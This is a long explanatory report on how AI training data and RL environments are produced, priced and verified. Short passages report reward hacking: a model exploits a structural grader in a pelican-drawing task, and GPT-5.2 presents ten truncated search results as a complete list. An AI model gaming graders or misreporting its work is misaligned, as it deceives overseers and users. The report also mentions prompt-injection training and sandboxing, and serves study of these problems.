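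In large-scale training experiments, Kang and colleagues found no degradation from rephrased pages at any scale they could foresee, but mixtures that included synthetic textbooks written from scratch showed the pattern that theories of model collapse predict. They tested only one generation of training on synthetic text. A developer who keeps the human text and ties new text to real documents can probably avoid runaway collapse. Rare facts are still the most likely to be lost, and much of what a model learns from deployment consists of such facts.

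### Pretraining with no natural data at all

Every model in these experiments had some contact with human text, so it is hard to tell what computation alone contributed. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed that contact in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They started two neural networks from random weights. One, the generator, writes short computer programs, and the other, the learner, trains to predict the programs' output one byte at a time. (A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store text, pictures and sound as bytes.) The programming language has eight basic instructions, such as "add one" and "repeat", plus ten abbreviations for common combinations. It can in principle express any computation, and every string of instructions runs without an error. One six-character program prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on.

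The generator needs a reward that leads it to useful programs. Rewarding difficulty would fail, because a program can make its output as hard as it likes to predict by copying random bytes. The researchers instead reward programs that extend what the learner has recently managed to learn. In round *e*, a program with output *y* earns

*r* = |*g*(*y*) · *P*[*θ*(*e*/2) − *θ*(*e*)]|

Here *g*(*y*) is the gradient, the direction in which the learner's weights would have to change to alter its error on *y*. The bracket is the change in the weights *θ* since the halfway point of training so far, and *P* rescales each weight's change as the training method does. Output that the learner already predicts well has almost no gradient, so it gets little reward. Random output has a gradient, but its direction is arbitrary and rarely lines up with the learner's progress. The generator trains on this reward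 by a method similar to GRPO, with a penalty that favours short programs. Each round also includes programs from earlier rounds and slightly altered copies of successful ones, which helps prevent the narrowing that ends many proposer-solver loops.

Within 512 rounds, the generator was writing programs that print Fibonacci numbers and geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers also drew 164 million programs at random, as many new programs as the generator would produce in more than 53,000 rounds, and found none that printed any of these sequences.

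They then tested the learner on natural data that it had never trained on. The error, or loss, is the number of bits it needs per byte, and guessing blindly costs 8. These are results for small groups of models with 1 million parameters each:

| Data | Trained on random programs | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
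| Speech | 3.93 | 2.27 |

As computing power *C* increased, the loss *L* fell along a power law, *L* = *E* + *AC*^(−*α*), where *E* is a floor that more computing cannot lower. For text, *α* was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removed about a quarter of the remaining distance to the floor. For music, *α* was 0.249, so it removed about 44%. Published values of *α* for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099.

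An exponent describes how quickly loss falls but not how low it gets. A loss of 5.34 bits on text is poor, because predicting from the character frequencies of English prose alone would give about 4.5 bits. Larger self-play models did better, but none of them learned English. They learned more general skills. Given a few examples, the learner could reverse strings, look up entries in a list or add two numbers, without any change to its weights. On addition, it began by guessing common bytes and copying earlier ones, then its predictions became uncertain, and after about eight examples it was adding correctly.

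Training on text from artificial grammars, a human-designed substitute for language, prepared models better than self-play did for natural text and computer code. Self-play was better for images, music and speech, which is consistent with the idea that models learn patterns from it that are common to many kinds of data.

### Universal structure and contingent information

Cowsik and colleagues explain the result by splitting what data can teach into two parts. Universal structure consists of patterns that recur in data from many sources, such as copying, nesting and repetition with variation. The rest is contingent information, such as the vocabulary of English or the habits of one warehouse. They propose that the loss behaves like

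*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*c^*b* + *C*/*D*u^*g*

*N* is the size of the model, *D*c is the amount of contingent information available to it, and *D*u is the amount of universal structure. *A*, *B*, *C* and the exponents are constants fitted to the data, and *C* here no longer means computing power. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. Self-play increases *D*u but does not change *D*c.

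Suppose a model is learning to predict the web shop's internal messages. Let *E* be 1.0, the term for model size 0.2, and the other two terms 6/√*D*c and 2/√*D*u.

| *D*c | *D*u | Loss from missing contingent information | Loss from missing universal structure | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 256 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 2.825 |
| 16 | Unlimited | 1.5 | 0 | 2.7 |
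| 64 | 256 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 2.075 |

Self-play lowers the loss a lot at first, but after the third row, even an unlimited amount more would lower it by only 0.125. Getting four times as many facts about the shop lowers it by 0.75.

The formula is a proposal, and the experiment tests only part of it. With no natural data, *D*c is zero and the formula, taken literally, gives an infinite loss, so the researchers fold the contingent term into a constant. They also tentatively suggest that if self-play improves about as fast as ordinary training, much of what ordinary training achieves may come from learning universal structure. However, similar exponents could have other causes.

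The experiment has other limits. All the models were thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, with fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers didn't use natural data to update the weights, but they did use the loss on web text and DNA to choose training settings, and they settled on the reward after trying several. They didn't use images, music or speech to tune those settings, so the results on those three are a cleaner test.

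The most practical result came from using self-play before ordinary training. After self-play, a model with 24.4 million parameters needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish learning, compared with 496 million when it started from random weights. For images, it needed 421 million tokens instead of 588 million. The difference in final loss was small, and the comparison leaves out the compute used for self-play, which a developer could spread over many later models.

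### Silver's case for learning without human data

Cowsik and colleagues do not expect self-play to replace natural data. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero at DeepMind, wants AI to depend far less on what people have produced. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, credit human data with making language models remarkably general, but predict that the next generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience. They argue, with AlphaGo Zero as their best precedent, that a system that imitates people has nothing left to copy once it reaches the limits of human knowledge, whereas one that acts and observes the results can keep learning.

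However, the essay argues only for depending less on human data, not on real-world data. VentureBeat describes Silver and Sutton's proposed systems as improving by gathering data from the world and interacting with it. An agent that ran its own chemistry experiments would need little human text, but it would need a laboratory. In Cowsik and colleagues' formula, those experiments would add to *D*c as well as *D*u.

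In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had left to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. By September it had added six people as cofounders, several of them from DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Its investors describe the goal as a "superlearner". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia promises a system that uses no pretraining or imitation and learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". In *The Superlearner*, Index Ventures expects that the superlearner, if it succeeds, will rediscover and then surpass humanity's greatest inventions, from language and science to mathematics and technology. These are investors' hopes, and neither description includes an experimental result.

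Some items on that list would be easier to rediscover than others. A system with a proof checker could work out much of mathematics on its own, but it would have to learn English from people. Science needs both reasoning and observation. A superlearner could develop calculus by reasoning alone, but it or its builders would have to measure the dose at which a drug damages the liver.

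## How are training environments built, and what limits their supply?

Developers today buy training environments such as a copy of a shop's order system, a spreadsheet program, or a software project with a bug in it. Ineffable Intelligence's investors imagine a whole world built to teach an AI system, but even these smaller environments take skilled work to build, and developers want many thousands of them.

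### Inside a simulated computer shop

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment where the agent handles customer support for a fictional online computer parts shop. Surge AI, which sells training data and environments, built the environment.

The shop starts with more than 2,500 records, covering customers, orders, products, warranties, promotions, company policies and eight other categories. The agent works with them through 23 tools. Some look up records, others change them (by processing a return, for example), and one checks whether computer parts are compatible. The designers kept some of the flaws and limits of real business software, including missing entries, conflicting timestamps and a search tool that returns at most ten results with no sign that more exist. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a certain product,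 it got exactly ten results, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list.

Each task comes with instructions and a grader. Suppose a customer writes that a new graphics card makes the computer shut down. The agent has to find the order, check the parts against one another and answer in line with the returns policy. The expert who devised the task also writes a rubric, and one criterion might be that the reply identifies the power supply as too weak for the card. A judge model checks the agent's final reply against every criterion. If the reply meets *m* of *n* criteria, the reward is

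*r* = *m*/*n*

A reply that meets four of five criteria earns 0.8 in training, but in testing a model passes a task only if it meets all the criteria.

The last part is the reset. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, each in its own container, a sealed package of software and data that starts out the same every time. A refund in one attempt doesn't affect the others. A real shop can't replay a conversation after refunding the customer. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a common set of commands for environments like this. "Reset" starts a fresh attempt, "step" carries out one action and returns a reward and what the agent can now see, and "state" reports the environment's current condition. A training program that uses these commands can run a word game or a calendar in the same way.

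### Real work in condensed form

Corecraft's shop is fictional, but many environments contain things that people made while doing real work. Computer code is the clearest case. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) explains how SWE-rebench turned public code into tasks. It started with 450,000 pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a software project. It kept those that solved a clearly described problem, became part of the main code and included changes to the tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and a program ran the tests before and after the change. SWE-rebench kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, all the failing tests passed after it and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, about one for every 21 pull requests.

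These tasks preserve some of what people learned from using the software, as do the old changes that Self-play SWE-RL undoes. Kourabi and Patel believe private code has become so valuable as a source of tasks that buyers acquire failed start-ups to get it.

Builders copy the pages of services such as DoorDash, a food delivery company, so that agents can practice using websites. A copy costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack, a workplace messaging service. Builders can also connect several copies, so an agent halfway through a programming task might get a message in the imitation Slack asking for a different feature.

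Experts such as finance professionals, doctors and lawyers supply much of the rest. They devise tasks in their own fields, write the expected solutions and specify how to score an attempt. This puts some of their unrecorded know-how into the environment, but only what they think to write down.

A company with users has a further advantage, because it can see what people ask for. Barber and Denain note that Cursor can build training tasks from its users' data. Kourabi and Patel expect Google to train its models on what it knows about how people use its popular spreadsheet and document programs. A model that has never been deployed may therefore gain deployment experience indirectly, by practising on requests that customers made to an earlier model.

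### What a task costs

Most of the prices Barber and Denain report for a single task fall between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex programming task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Exclusive use of an environment costs four or five times as much as shared use. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. That sum is still small compared with spending on computing, since projections put OpenAI's computing costs for research and development at about $19 billion in 2026.

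Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay more for each task. All three work at Mechanize, which sells environments. They value computing power at $15 per million tokens, the price users then paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. At that price, one attempt that takes 500,000 tokens costs $7.50, and 64 attempts cost $480. Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. A developer who bought a poor task for $100 to save money could waste most of that $2,400.

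Two of the inputs deserve a closer look. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year, while attempts at the time averaged about 100,000. Erdil and colleagues also take the figure of 64 attempts from the training of DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's own report gives 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero, the same number that Mehta and colleagues used. The result changes a good deal with these choices:

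| Tokens per attempt | Attempts per run | Cost of one run | Cost of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 64 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | 64 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | 16 | $120 | $600 |

Harder tasks raise the cost again because a model needs more attempts to succeed at least once. If it succeeds in 2% of its attempts, 64 attempts will include at least one success about 73% of the time, compared with about 28% for 16 attempts.

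The calculation shows how much computing a bad task can waste, but not how much more a model learns from a $2,000 task than from a $200 one, and Mechanize has an interest in the answer. Erdil and colleagues also predicted that developers would move away from tasks that programs generate in bulk, but an experiment by Zeng and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They compared their own generated exercises with DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems that took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. Training on the generated exercises improved the same small model's results by about two percentage points more than training on DeepMath-103K did. Each exercise cost almost nothing, but people had carefully designed the 400 programs that produced them. Experts may achieve more by designing generators than by writing single tasks, at least for puzzles and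 mathematics, where a program can vary the problem indefinitely.

### Why supply is hard to increase

Some training environments need experts who are scarce no matter how much a company will pay. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that a model reads. He told the publication Transformer that this work requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and that few of them are available to hire. He also warned that building environments too quickly just produces "slop".

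Barber and Denain's interviewees worry more about managing experts than about finding them. A company with hundreds of contractors has to make sure they check their tasks properly and don't simply have a language model write them. Agents learn the faults of the websites they train on, and one researcher complained that many copied websites are buggy because their builders had a model write the code and did little else.

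Tasks also remain useful for only a limited time. Several interviewees want a model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of attempts before they train it on a task, and one suggested discarding the task once the model passes about 70% of the time. A developer therefore needs new, harder tasks every time its model improves, and fewer and fewer people can write them.

Reward hacking was the interviewees' greatest concern. A model makes thousands of attempts, so it is likely to find any weakness in a grader, and training then makes it exploit that weakness more often. In one example from the Agentic AI Foundation, a model wrote code to draw a pelican and a bicycle. The grader checked the drawing's structure and gave credit for shapes that resembled a bicycle, so the model could score well without learning to draw the pelican. The developers added a judge that assessed the picture itself, but its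 feedback wasn't informative enough to help that model.

Graders can also penalize good work. Sergio Paniego, who trained a model to paint with code, found that an attempt received a zero whenever the scoring program crashed or ran out of time. The model was learning to avoid paintings that might have been good, so he excluded those attempts from training.

### Can models build the environments?

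Zeng and colleagues tried to have leading models write their training environments but found it hard to maintain quality without human help, and wrote all 400 by hand instead. The models' instructions were sometimes ambiguous, their problem generators were unreliable or repetitive, and their verifiers could not handle the variety of answers that models give. The models were particularly bad at finding problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Sudoku is one such problem. A person can make a puzzle by filling in a valid grid and hiding some of the numbers, and a program can check an answer against the rules without solving the puzzle.

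They also trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Each increase in the number of environments improved the results. A single environment could already produce unlimited problems, but more practice at one task, such as sorting, doesn't teach a model a different one, such as planning a route.

Later systems automate much more of the work. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026) finds that most of them follow similar steps. A model writes a task, a database and tools, a program tries to run them, and the model uses any error messages to repair the code. One system, Agent World Model, built 1,000 environments this way, and more than 85% of them ran on the first try.

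An environment that runs may still contain an impossible task. Endless Terminals has a strong model attempt each task 16 times and keeps only the tasks that the model solves at least once. This filter removes about half of the tasks that reach it. It also limits the supply to tasks an existing model can already solve, which matters less to a company that is catching up than to one with the best model. Builders can avoid this limit by breaking a working system, as in the self-play experiments with planted bugs, because the original state proves that a solution exists.

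Adding more environments eventually brings little benefit. In Agent-World, another system that Jiaxin Zhang reviews, average scores roughly doubled as the number of environments rose from none to a few hundred, then levelled off. After each round of training, a second agent identified the environments where the agent being trained did worst and requested new tasks to target those weaknesses. This improved scores further from round to round, although most systems of this kind have run for only a couple of rounds.

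*EnvHarness* (2026) points out that each generator also works in only one domain, so a program that builds practice websites cannot build programming projects. *EnvHarness* instead attaches adjustable components to existing environments. Agents trained with RL in the modified versions scored up to 6.5 points higher than agents trained in the originals.

Automatic generation helps most with increasing the number of environments. Once people have worked out how to represent a shop, a model can produce a thousand simulated shops, but it cannot supply the facts about a particular hospital that are needed to simulate its admissions desk.

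### Does the training carry over?

A good score in the environment where a model practised is weak evidence of general ability. Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model with 357 billion parameters, with one pass through 1,000 of Corecraft's tasks. Its pass rate on 150 unseen tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, or about 17 more tasks. The paper reports 33.49% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 36.86% for GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting, so this brief training brought GLM-4.6 level with strong commercial models. But the unseen tasks used the same shop, tools and policies as the training tasks.

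The results outside Corecraft are more informative. The model gained 7.4 points on another test of retail customer service, 6.8 on long tasks across 32 software applications, and 4.5 on a test of making several tool calls at once. In Corecraft it had become better at multi-step work, respecting constraints and writing replies, and at least some of what it learned evidently helped on the other tests. Mehta and colleagues think the realism of the environment and the quality of the rubrics contributed, but claim only that the results are consistent with this. A direct test would be to train the same model in a cruder version of the shop and compare the results.

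Endless Terminals shows that gains on generated tasks can transfer poorly. Its agents, which operate a computer by typing commands, improved a great deal on those tasks. But their scores on TerminalBench 2.0, a similar set of tasks written by people, stayed low unless the model had first learned the format of the work by imitating good examples. Jiaxin Zhang points out that developers rarely measure how closely their generated tasks resemble the test, so some apparent transfer may come from practice on near-copies of the questions.

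Training environments don't always need realistic detail. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), programs generate fictional worlds from fixed rules, with no people or language models involved, and the agent searches them for answers. Because the program sets every fact in its world, it can check answers exactly and produce new questions without human work. Agents trained this way became consistently better at searching for real information. This makes sense because following one clue to the next doesn't depend on whether the facts are true. Realistic detail probably matters more for tasks like customer service, which depend much more on how people behave.

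### Simulated people and tidy instructions

Overly precise instructions can make a task much easier. Calendar Gym, built by the data company Turing, asks an agent to schedule meetings when it can see only part of other people's calendars. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions gave each calendar's exact identifier, but about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language. An agent that always trains with identifiers gets no practice at working out which calendar is meant, which is a large part of the job.

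Language models that play the customer cause similar trouble. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take over the customer's part in τ-bench, a test of agents that serve the customers of an airline and a shop. They also tried 31 language models in the same part and kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. The customers played by GPT-4o, for example, behaved quite differently from people:

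| Share of the customer's messages that ... | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A simulated customer often gives a full name, an email address, an order number and the date in one message, so the agent never has to ask for them. A typical person gives a first name and says they need help with a return. Simulated customers also tend to work politely around an agent's mistakes instead of complaining as people do.

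The people in the study often judged attempts differently from τ-bench's verifier, which compares the database's final state with the expected one. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the attempts that the verifier failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the attempts that it passed. The verifier may still be right in some of these cases, because a customer can't see the database and may not notice an incorrect entry. But an agent trained only on the verifier's score would not be rewarded for much of what customers value.

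Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can either underestimate or overestimate an agent's success with people. They chose 18 retail tasks of evenly spaced difficulty, from ones that the agent had always failed in five runs with a simulated customer to ones that it had always completed. Its average success with simulated customers was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with participants in the United States. The differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on those it had completed 60% of the time. Chance explains part of the first difference, since an agent will usually do somewhat better when it repeats tasks that were selected because it had failed them five times in a row.

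The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, switching from one model to another raised it from 67.0% to 75.9%. Among the American participants, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation predicted results less accurately for the second group.

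Both studies tested finished agents with participants playing customers, so neither measures how much an agent loses by training with simulated customers. There is still a clear risk, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever works, and an agent whose simulated customers volunteer everything can do well without learning to ask questions. Giving the simulator better instructions may not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. They suggest improving simulators with real conversations, which a company with many users already has.

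### Training without the live internet

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop giving its most advanced models access to the live internet during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to a series of incidents. *Rogue AI threat* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company's reasons were the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives the main safeguard at the research stage as keeping models in sandboxes, environments sealed off from outside systems.

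A model that practises web research under this policy needs saved or invented pages. The policy helps training in one way, because an agent in a sealed environment cannot cheat by looking up a published solution, a problem that one of Barber and Denain's interviewees described. *PhantomEnvironments* suggests that a model can learn to search in fictional worlds, without the real web.

However, builders now have to supply everything else an agent would have encountered online. Real services require logins, limit how often a program can use them and change the format of their data. Jiaxin Zhang counts these among the features environments still reproduce poorly. Most environments also don't change while the agent thinks, whereas a real flight can sell out in that time. If builders leave out such a feature, the agent first encounters it after release, and the developer learns of the omission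 from failed tasks.

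## Which kinds of work have no cheap way to check success?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. For a lot of valuable work, that score comes late, is expensive to get or is open to dispute, however accurate the simulation is. In a simulated shop, for example, a program can immediately check whether an agent refunded the right order, but not whether the customer will still be buying there next year.

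### Producing an answer and checking it

A crossword may take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid takes a minute. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The gap varies widely between tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them. For some tasks, checking is harder than proposing an answer. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

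Preparation can make checking easier. Writing an answer key for a mathematics competition takes effort once, and each later check takes almost none. *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that a program can check only with privileged information, such as an answer key. A key covers only questions that somebody has already answered, so a developer can train a model on a thousand closed court cases but has no key for a case that a judge will hear next year.

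Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which a layperson can quickly see is working. A layperson can check the visible parts, for example by uploading a photograph and watching it appear, but can't tell whether an attacker could read private messages, because that depends on every input anyone might send. Researchers disagree about how common such hard-to-check cases are. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* tentatively attributes its author's differences with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to Christiano's belief that solutions are generally easy to check.

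### Wei's five conditions

Wei's "verifier's law" is the claim that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The verdict follows the quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
- The score is graded, so it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

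Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size meets all five. Google has used AlphaEvolve, a system that works by sophisticated guessing and checking, on problems like this. Measuring a proposed arrangement takes a moment, nobody disputes the result, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon is a slightly better answer. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years, because fast and reliable checks let a network go through many training updates and learn a lot from each one.

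Codebreaking shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose a model has to guess the key to an encrypted message, and the key is one of 2¹²⁸ numbers. A program can test each guess almost instantly and without error, but a guess with one wrong digit scores no better than one with every digit wrong. Like the small Qwen model that never managed to combine two operations, this model would have no first success to build on, so training would fail despite the nearly perfect check. This doesn't refute Wei's prediction, which covers only solvable problems.

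Content writing is a more serious counterexample. Readers disagree about whether an article is good, and no program can reliably judge it, yet language models learned to write well early on. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) left content writing out of *Remote Labor Index*, a test built from freelance projects, because AI could already do many writing projects. Models learned to write mainly in pretraining, which does meet Wei's conditions because each prediction can be checked against the text. But this checks how well a model imitates writers, not whether its writing is good. Wei's law therefore fits reinforcement learning better than training in general, since a model can learn a lot without a verifier when good examples are plentiful.

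### Why a check can be expensive

Sometimes the result comes late. A programmer can fix the web shop's leap-year bug in a way that passes every test but makes the code harder to change. The problem shows up two years later, when a colleague spends a week on a task that should have taken an hour. By then the team has made hundreds of other changes, and nobody can say how much of the delay the old fix caused.

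Chance can also hide the effect of good work. Suppose a new way of managing young companies raises their chance of surviving five years from 50% to 55%, a worthwhile gain. Whether a single company survives is almost no evidence of whether the method works. A researcher would need about 1,560 companies that use the method and as many that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

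Other checks need physical objects. Engineers can simulate a new chip, but some faults appear only once the chip is made, and each manufacturing run takes months. Laboratory and clinical trials are slow for similar reasons.

Experts may also disagree about what is good. In a study of freelance projects by Mazeika and colleagues, judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time on whether a client would accept an AI system's work in place of a professional's. They agreed only 56.9% of the time on which of two AI systems had done better or whether they had tied, where guessing would give 33%. They seldom picked opposite winners, so most of the disagreement was over ties. This is a difficulty for methods such as GRPO, which rely on comparing outputs, the kind of judgement that people found harder.

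In business and politics, the result depends on how other people react. A shop that cuts its prices may win customers until a rival does the same, and the owner can't replay the month at the old prices to compare the results. Records of earlier price wars help only as long as competitors keep behaving as they did then.

Finally, a failed attempt may do harm. The bug-fixing agent can fail six times out of eight in a sandbox and learn from all eight attempts. A model that learned to set drug doses this way would have to give some patients dangerous doses. Learning from hospital records is safer, but they mostly cover doses that doctors already thought sensible, so they contain little about the effects of other doses.

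### Ten kinds of work

Most work has more than one of these problems. The delays and costs below are rough orders of magnitude and exclude the cost of building the check.

| Work | Available check | Delay | Cost of one check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | A proof checker such as Lean | Seconds to hours | Cents to dollars | Somebody must first state the theorem correctly |
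| Code correctness | A set of tests | Seconds to hours | Cents to dollars | Tests miss cases that their writers did not foresee |
| Code that must last for years | Later faults, and the time that changes take | Months to years | Thousands of dollars of programmers' time | Later changes blur the result |
| Chip design | Simulation, then a manufactured chip | Hours, then months | Up to tens of millions of dollars for an advanced chip | Simulation misses some physical faults |
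| Forecasting | The event itself | Days to decades | Almost nothing | Each question has only one outcome, and chance affects it |
| Drug discovery | Laboratory tests, then clinical trials | Weeks, then years | Thousands of dollars, then many millions | Success in the laboratory often fails to carry over to patients |
| Diagnosis | Further tests and the course of the illness | Hours to years | Tens to thousands of dollars | Treatment changes the course of the illness |
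| Legal advice | Another lawyer's review, or a court ruling | Hours, or years | Hundreds of dollars, or far more | Most disputes settle, so no court tests the advice |
| Teaching | Examinations, then later success | Months, then years | Tens of dollars per pupil for an examination | Examinations reward coaching, and other influences matter |
| Running a company | Profit and survival | Months to decades | The money at stake | Luck and rivals matter, and nobody can rerun the company's history |

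Many of these kinds of work have a quick check that is incomplete and a slow one that people trust more. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the technology company ByteDance, reproduces this arrangement in 134 long tasks. An agent can test its own work as often as it likes, and it can also submit the work to a separate judge that applies hidden tests or criteria. Five models spent 12 hours on each task, three times over. Averaged over all the tasks, a model's best score so far after *t* hours closely followed

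*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^*β*)

where *S*max is the score that the curve approaches, *t*mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and *β* sets how steep the climb is. The same type of curve fitted Lean proofs and office work of the kind that judges mark with a rubric. Agents can evidently make steady progress on work that has no exact verifier, as long as somebody gives them informative feedback. But the hidden judges replied during the run. None of them took six months, as a customer or a court might.

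### How much practice fits into a year

If each attempt has to wait for the result of the one before, the delay caps the number of attempts that fit in a year, which has about 31.5 million seconds. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps.

| Time until the verdict | Rounds of feedback a year | Waiting time for 10,400 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 31.5 million | 2.9 hours |
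| One week | 52 | 200 years |
| Five years | 0.2 | 52,000 years |

Running attempts in parallel can average out much of the noise, but it doesn't let any attempt build on the result of another, which is how a learner gets from a beginner's mistakes to an expert's. DeepSeek's model made 512 attempts in each step, and a developer with enough money could start a million five-year trials on the same day, but none of them could learn from the others' results. If the developer started a new batch every week, results would arrive weekly after the first five years, but each would concern the decisions of a model that was five years out of date.

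Old records avoid the wait, because it is already over. Forecasting is the clearest example.

### Forecasting: an exact verifier that takes its time

If a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March, anyone can check by April whether the bank did. This check is exact and hard to cheat, provided that the question was clear and the forecaster can't influence the event.

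Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a language model on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a website where people bet on the news. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, came out in July 2025, and the forecasts it practised on had dates from August 2025 to February 2026, so it could not have learned the outcomes in pretraining. For each forecast it searched an archive of news that stopped at the forecast's date, read articles, ran calculations and gave a probability for every possible outcome. Its main reward was based on the Brier score:

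Σ (*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

Here *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gave to outcome *k*, and *o*ₖ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.42. Saying 100% gives an average of 0.60, and saying 50% gives 0.50. Forecasters therefore get the best average score by reporting the true chance, even though each event either happens or doesn't.

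Ye and colleagues also had the model forecast each event on an average of about four dates, and scored each forecast against the outcome. They then tested it on 230 events from March to May 2026.

| Forecaster | Most probable outcome was correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| After training on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
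| After training on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model without this training | 50.0% | 0.624 |

After training on a thousand resolved questions, the model matched a much stronger one but still did worse than the people betting on Polymarket. On a geometric average, the probability it gave the actual outcome was about two-thirds of the bettors', up from about half before training.

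The model improved mostly by getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. When Ye and colleagues gave the same articles to the model before and after training, the trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 better. The trained version had also learned to find more useful articles, but these improved its forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016. With no articles, it was still 0.035 better, so part of what it learned was to give more sensible probabilities in general.

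GRPO, the standard training method, needed a change to cope with chance. It divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose a model's forecasts for an event cluster around 90%. If the event happens, they all get similar scores. If it doesn't, small differences between the forecasts affect their scores about nine times as much. Dividing by the spread shrinks the larger update to the size of the smaller one, so surprises count for too little and the model becomes overconfident. Ye and colleagues left out the division. In comparison runs that kept it, the model's probabilities got steadily worse, although it picked the right outcome about as often.

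Other researchers have had success with similar methods. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested a group of trained forecasters on 1,265 Polymarket questions. The group beat leading models of the time and forecast well enough to make money from betting. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes similar training for a 32-billion-parameter model, which makes four forecasts for each event and receives rewards once the outcome is known.

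Training on past events doesn't remove the delay for long-range forecasts. Once a model's training data covers the autumn of 2025, questions about that autumn test its memory rather than its ability to forecast. To practise five-year forecasts on real outcomes, a developer needs a model whose knowledge stops at least five years ago, or must wait. The same applies to other work whose results are slow to appear, where missing records can be a further difficulty. News archives show what forecasters could have known at the time, but few companies have kept a comparable record of what their managers knew before each decision.

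### Does ability follow the ease of checking?

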